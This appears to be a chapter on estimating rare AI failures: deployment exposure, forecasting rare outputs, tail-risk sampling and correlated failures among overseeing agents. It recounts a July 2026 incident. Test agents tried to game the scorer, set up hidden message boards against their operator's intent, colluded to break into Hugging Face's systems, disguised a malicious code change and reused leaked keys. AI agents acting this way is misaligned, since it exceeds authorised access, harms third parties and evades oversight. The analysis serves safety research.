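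A change to the software also weakens the evidence from earlier use. A correction can introduce a fault that is worse than the old one. Littlewood and Strigini cite large systems that engineers had corrected for so long that the next correction was as likely to make them worse as better. The FAA therefore requires manufacturers to reassess an aircraft's safety after any modification, though the existing assessment may still be valid. Evidence from earlier use can still apply if separate evidence gives good reason to believe that the new version is at least as safe as the old one.

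Frequent updates can replace one shared risk with a series of new ones, as in the program that rewrites itself. In the earlier example, a million uses without a failure would reduce the probability that the software has the one-in-100,000 fault from 10% to about 0.0005%. If the next update has a 1% chance of introducing a similar fault, the probability that the software has such a fault rises to about 1%.

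## One language model in many copies: rare acts and joint failures

Companies run thousands of copies of a popular language model at once, so the horizon is the total use of all the copies. A thousand copies running for a day have the same exposure as one copy running for a thousand days. If each copy has a 0.1% chance of a violation per day and violations are independent, the chance of at least one violation is 1 − 0.999^1000, or 63%, in both cases.

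Copies of one model share their weights (the numbers that training has set), so they may not fail independently. For 1,000 copies on one day, dependence changes the picture like this:

| | Independent copies | Half of each copy's risk shared | Fully dependent copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one copy fails | 63% | 39% | 0.1% |
| Two or more fail | 26% | 9% | 0.1% |
| All 1,000 fail | 1 in 10^3,000 | 0.05% | 0.1% |
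| Average number of failures | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The best column depends on the harm. The operator should prefer fully dependent copies if a single violation is already a disaster. Independent copies are far safer if people can cope with one bad copy but not with a thousand.

Copies and days are interchangeable only in this calculation. An operator who runs one copy can switch it off after its first violation, but with a thousand copies, several may fail before anyone notices the first. A thousand days also bring new users, tasks and software that a single day does not, so one day without violations across a thousand copies is weaker evidence about next year than a thousand days without violations from one copy.

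### Forecasting behaviour too rare for a test

Safety tests typically use hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models answer billions a day. At a billion queries a day, a behaviour with a one-in-a-billion chance per query has a 63% chance of appearing at least once on any given day. Testers would need to run about three billion queries without seeing the behaviour to show with 95% confidence that its chance per query is no higher than one in a billion.

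In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) extrapolate from much smaller tests. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same query can produce a refusal 9,999 times and a dangerous answer once. The researchers call the chance that a query produces a particular behaviour the query's elicitation probability. Testers can estimate it by sampling many answers or, if the behaviour is one specific answer, calculate it exactly from the probability the model assigns to each word. They can therefore measure how likely each query was to produce the behaviour, even if none did.

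The forecast has four steps:

1. Find the elicitation probability p of every test query.
2. Convert each p to a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
4. Extend the line to the share 1/n, to estimate the most dangerous query among n.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the upper tail of a distribution approaches one of three standard shapes. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel shape, for which the line is straight. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that one query in n reaches or exceeds. The line then implies

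−ln Q(n) = C × n^(−c)

for two positive constants C and c. Suppose a test of 100 queries finds that one query in ten has at least a one-in-a-million chance of producing the behaviour, and that the worst query has a one-in-10,000 chance. Each tenfold increase in the number of queries then multiplies the exponent by two thirds, from 6 to 4 to 2.67 and so on:

| Number of queries | Elicitation probability of the worst one | Source |
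|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Test |
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | Test |
| 1,000 | 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 10,000 | 1 in 60 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 15 | Forecast |

If this curve holds throughout, the average chance per query is about 1.3 in 100,000. Testers who sampled one answer to each of their 100 queries would have a 0.13% chance of seeing the behaviour, but over 100,000 queries it has a 74% chance of appearing at least once. Nearly two thirds of the risk comes from the most dangerous 0.1% of queries, and a test of 100 queries would usually contain none of these.

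### How accurate the forecasts are

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A model wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. They used tests of 100, 500 or 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when forecasting from 900 queries to 90,000.

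The average forecast was off by 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. Since 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten, the other 28% must have been off by a factor of at least about 3,000 on average. Most of the probabilities were tiny, so a forecast could be off by a large factor and still misstate the risk only slightly. Average errors were below two percentage points. The method underestimated the worst query's probability 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten, underestimated it 72% of the time.

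The paper also forecasts the chance of at least one bad answer among up to 500,000 queries. Its forecasts, made from tests of 1,000 queries, were off by an average factor of 20, compared with about 300 for the simpler method. The larger deployments reused the same 100,000 queries, so they contained no new kinds of request.

Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which is quick to calculate but misses every other way of giving the same information. In a smaller test with sampled answers, the method correctly forecast in 75% of cases whether at least one query would get harmful information more than half the time.

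Jones and colleagues also tested for behaviour that nobody had asked for. They gave a Claude model multiple-choice questions about gaining power or avoiding shutdown, along with 100,000 sets of background instructions, such as the role of a health assistant. For questions on which no test instructions had made the model prefer the bad option, the forecast of that option's highest probability was off by 14 percentage points on average, modestly better than the simpler method's 18.

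The method uses only the ten highest scores, so one unusual query can tilt the whole line, and a small test may not reach the part of the tail where the line is straight. The test queries must also come from the same source as the later ones. Attackers break this condition when they adapt to the model. If one user publishes a query that works half the time, thousands of others can repeat it, and the deployment no longer resembles a random sample. The forecast would also be unreliable if the model behaved differently when it recognised a test. The method was tested on extrapolations of at most three orders of magnitude, while going from 1,000 test queries to a billion real ones requires six.

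### Measuring a small chance with fewer samples

The forecast needs the elicitation probability of each query, and estimating a small probability by ordinary sampling takes many samples. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (April 2026), Angell, Singhal and colleagues reduce the number needed by taking most of their samples from a deliberately unsafe version of the model and then correcting for the difference. They create this version by adding a fixed pattern to the model's internal activity, which makes harmful answers more likely.

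Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts and the unsafe version gives one half the time, with each harmful answer 5,000 times as likely under the unsafe version. About 250 of 500 samples from the unsafe version will be harmful. To correct for the higher likelihood, each is counted as 1/5,000 of an answer. The estimated rate is then 250/5,000 divided by 500, or one in 10,000, which matches the original model's rate. If testers instead drew 500 samples from the original model, they would have a 95% chance of seeing no harmful answers.

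In practice the correction differs from answer to answer. If the unsafe version rarely writes a kind of harmful answer that the original sometimes gives, a single such answer gets a huge weight and can distort the estimate. Angell and colleagues therefore mix the two versions, or let the unsafe one write only the opening words, and choose the mixture that should give the steadiest estimates. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling to reach similar results.

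They also counted how many of 313 harmful requests got a harmful answer. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its single most likely answer to each request, 1.6% of the requests got one. With 10,000 sampled answers per request, 74% got at least one. Some of this increase could come from errors by the model that judged the answers. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer for 63% of requests even if every answer were harmless.

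The chance of a harmful answer can depend heavily on how a request is worded. The model Phi-4 had about a one-in-a-million chance of answering one request about spreading xenophobia harmfully, but a 19% chance for the most dangerous of 25 ordinary rewordings. A tester who measures the risk for one wording very precisely may therefore learn little about how the model will respond when other users word the same request differently.

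Angell and colleagues predicted the worst query in a deployment from the estimated risks of 30% of their reworded requests, then checked the prediction against the other 70%. The prediction was accurate, but almost every request had rewordings in both groups, so this was easier than predicting the response to new requests. The smallest estimates, including one of about five in a trillion, are also unchecked, because the 10,000 ordinary samples used for comparison are too few to confirm risks anywhere near that small. The method requires access to the model's weights, and the researchers tested it only on single answers from models that don't reason at length first.

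### Seven hundred agents and one discovery

Both methods treat each answer as a separate random draw. This is reasonable when copies of a model answer different users and have no contact with each other. In July 2026, however, agents run by OpenAI had contact with each other, against the company's intentions.

From 7 July, OpenAI tested how well tens of thousands of agents could exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from each other and from the internet. Many had tasks that were impossible by the permitted method, and some of these agents looked for a way to cheat and found that they could leave messages in a shared store of software packages. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents used this message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of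 them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's technical report describes how they gained access to parts of Hugging Face's production systems and to private data.

Most of the agents were looking for information about how the test was scored. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task, but they expected the scorer to also check how they had obtained it. METR found that OpenAI used no such check, so the agents could have passed by just submitting the answers. Hundreds of agents therefore acted on the same mistake, drawn from the same published description of the test.

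Whether an agent joined the attack depended heavily on what other agents had found. On 11 July one agent discovered a way to read files on Hugging Face's servers, and another repeated it and posted the method. The share of agents on the board taking part in the attack then rose from about 20% to over 90%. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 480 joined. If each had joined independently at the earlier 20% rate, the expected number joining would have been about 107, and the chance of more than 150 joining would have been less than one in 100,000.

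Multiplying a rate per agent by the number of agents would have misdescribed this event. Suppose that each of 1,200 agents has a one-in-10,000 chance of making the key discovery during a run, and that 700 join the attack whenever any of them makes it. Testing agents one at a time would give a rate of 0.01% and an expected 0.12 attackers per run. Averaging over many full runs would give 6.6% and 79 attackers. But about one run in nine would have 700 attackers, and the rest would have none.

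For the same reason, the 700 agents together provide closer to one piece of evidence than 700 about how often such attacks begin. METR's figures also leave out most of the agents OpenAI launched, because METR studied only those that found the board. Nobody knows how many of the others would have joined if they had found it.

Besides having the messages in common, about 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of a single internal research model. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) names that model as the main driver and says the agents were running with reduced safeguards. OpenAI's technical report adds that the company had trained the model for persistence and collaboration with other agents, during a period when agents in training already had an unintended message board.

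Agents occasionally restrained one another. One agent considered emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, but first asked the board to consent or object. METR reports that ethical concerns stopped this plan. But most agents that recognised the attack as outside their task joined anyway, often to help the others.

The attack also showed how little time an operator may have when many copies act together. It ran from 11 to 13 July, but OpenAI didn't find evidence linking its agents to the attack until 20 July. OpenAI had received earlier warnings, including an alert on 27 June that staff traced to agents using the package store as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the test did not have to be stopped.

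### One draw or a risk renewed with every use

Yudkowsky, writing about programs that rewrite themselves, distinguished one shared risk from a fresh risk at every step. The same distinction applies to a deployed model. On one view, most of the risk was determined by the end of training, because the model's goals are either sound or not and every copy has the same ones. On the other view, each day, update and context brings a new risk, because a model with no bad goals can still misread an instruction or meet a combination of circumstances that leads it to do harm.

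The two views can agree about a small trial and disagree completely about a large deployment. Suppose that each copy handles 1,000 uses a day. On the first view, let there be a 10% chance that the model is unsound, in which case it does serious harm at the first suitable opportunity, and let one use in a million offer such an opportunity. On the second view, let every use carry a one-in-ten-million risk, which gives the same average. The chance of at least one serious violation is then:

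| Deployment | One draw | Renewed risk |
|---|---|---|
| One copy for a year | 3.1% | 3.6% |
| 1,000 copies for a day | 6.3% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 copies for a week | 10% | 50% |
| 1,000 copies for a year | 10% | Practically 100% |

If the risk depends only on whether the model was unsound from the start, running more copies doesn't make that more likely, but people find out sooner. If the risk recurs as the model runs, each extra copy adds to it. Frequent updates make these two cases more alike because each update can change whether the model is sound, as it can with aircraft software.

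The evidence suggests that each time a model receives a harmful request, there is a new chance that it will comply. A single yes-or-no property of the model can't explain its answers, because Angell and colleagues found that the same model usually refused the same request but occasionally complied, and that rewording the request could turn a negligible chance of compliance into a large one.

The July incident fits the first view better in some respects. Once the opportunity was clear, over 90% of the agents took it, so random variation between copies made little difference. The agents also kept building message boards, as they had in May. On 6 July OpenAI replaced the package store, which according to METR erased the messages on it. By 8 July agents had set up two new boards within about five hours of each other, and the agent that started the second didn't know about the first. This looks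 like a stable tendency that appears whenever circumstances allow. But the circumstances also mattered, and the agents had read each other's messages, so we can't tell from their agreement what each would have done alone.

Researchers could separate these explanations by placing many copies in the same realistic situation, each with the same opportunity to break the rules and no messages from other agents. If nearly all copies break the rules, or nearly all refuse, the model has a fixed disposition for that situation. If 30% break them, chance within each run matters a great deal. The researchers would then have to vary the situation, because if the disposition reverses whenever the wording changes, a large deployment would face a new chance of failure with each new wording.

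Records from several versions of a model would also help. Suppose that ten versions with equal use have ten serious violations between them. Under renewed risk, about four versions should have none and few should have more than three. If one version has all ten, the cause is more likely a property of that version. Companies would have to count incidents rather than individual violations, because one event like July's would otherwise add hundreds of violations to a single version. They would also have to allow for similar training, which could give several versions the same fault.

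The change in hazard over time also helps distinguish the two explanations. If some versions are sound and others aren't, the average hazard should fall as developers discover and withdraw the unsound ones, then jump when a new version arrives. Under renewed risk, the hazard should stay level as long as the use stays the same. This comparison works only if unsound versions have had a chance to act.

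No one has yet made these observations for serious deliberate harm on the scale needed. It seems most plausible that such harm would come from a combination of a tendency that training gives all copies and new contexts that trigger it. If so, an operator would need to test each new version for such tendencies and limit what its copies can do in untested situations.

### Dividing control among several agents

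An operator who can't trust a single agent might require several to agree. Suppose three agents must all approve an action before a program carries it out, and each wrongly approves 1% of harmful actions. If they err independently, all three approve only one harmful action in a million. But if a tenth of each agent's wrong approvals come from a cause that affects all three, they jointly approve about one in 1,000. As with voting, adding more agents with the same weakness would hardly lower that rate.

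The evidence gives little reason to assume that errors are independent. On questions about Colombian law, models that were wrong usually chose the same wrong answer. Programs written separately by AI coding agents failed together far more often than they would if their failures were independent. These tests involved exam questions and code, though, and errors in approving harmful acts could follow a different pattern.

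The July incident is more direct evidence, though it is only one event at one company. About 5% of the attackers were agents of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model that was running with its cybersecurity filters off during the incident. OpenAI found 1,074 records of the internal model's agents using the board and 122 of GPT-5.6 Sol's. If METR's percentages apply to the 700 attackers, about 62% of the internal model's agents on the board joined, compared with 29% of GPT-5.6 Sol's. GPT-5.6 Sol's agents were therefore less likely to join, but the two models' failures were still far from independent. The difference may also have other causes, such as when the agents started or how long they could run. METR mentions reports of similar message boards among other companies' agents, so the tendency to build them may not be limited to OpenAI's models.

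METR's investigation had the same problem. The records were so long that METR relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of them, although copies of that model had taken part in the attack. In one record, an attacking agent had submitted a malicious change to private code under a harmless description. The agent that analysed the record didn't clearly state that this was deceptive. A second agent reviewed the analysis and suggested that the first may have overstated the concern, partly because the other agents on the board had approved the change. METR found no specific evidence that either analysis agent lied, but the second review made the error worse, and a person had to catch it.

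Operators could instead give each agent only narrow powers, so that no single agent can do much harm. This safeguard also depends on keeping the agents apart. In July, one agent found exposed login details and a weakness in Hugging Face's systems, and others built on its posts to get much deeper access. METR judges that the group reached some milestones even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. Some agents gave up their own chance of passing the test to run risky experiments for the rest.

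Agents can also be connected through the files they leave behind. According to OpenAI, on 19 July agents built on a different internal model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in the package store, and used them to regain administrator access to it. An operator who wants to keep agents apart therefore has to clear shared storage and replace exposed keys, as well as block messages.

The agents on the board had their own system of holds and vetoes, which they sometimes followed sensibly. But a right to object is of little use if there is no time to use it. In one case described by METR, an agent announced a risky step, allowed about 40 seconds for objections, and went ahead when nobody replied. A rule that blocks an action until someone approves it would have prevented this, but it would also stop work whenever the approvers are slow.

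Before relying on several agents, an operator can test whether they fail together. Suppose two agents each wrongly approve 1% of harmful actions. In a test of 10,000 harmful actions, both agents should approve about one of the same actions if their errors are independent, and about 11 if a tenth of their errors have a shared cause. A test of that size could reveal serious dependence, but it would be far too small to measure a joint failure rate of one in a million, a limit that also applies to tests of separately written aircraft programs.
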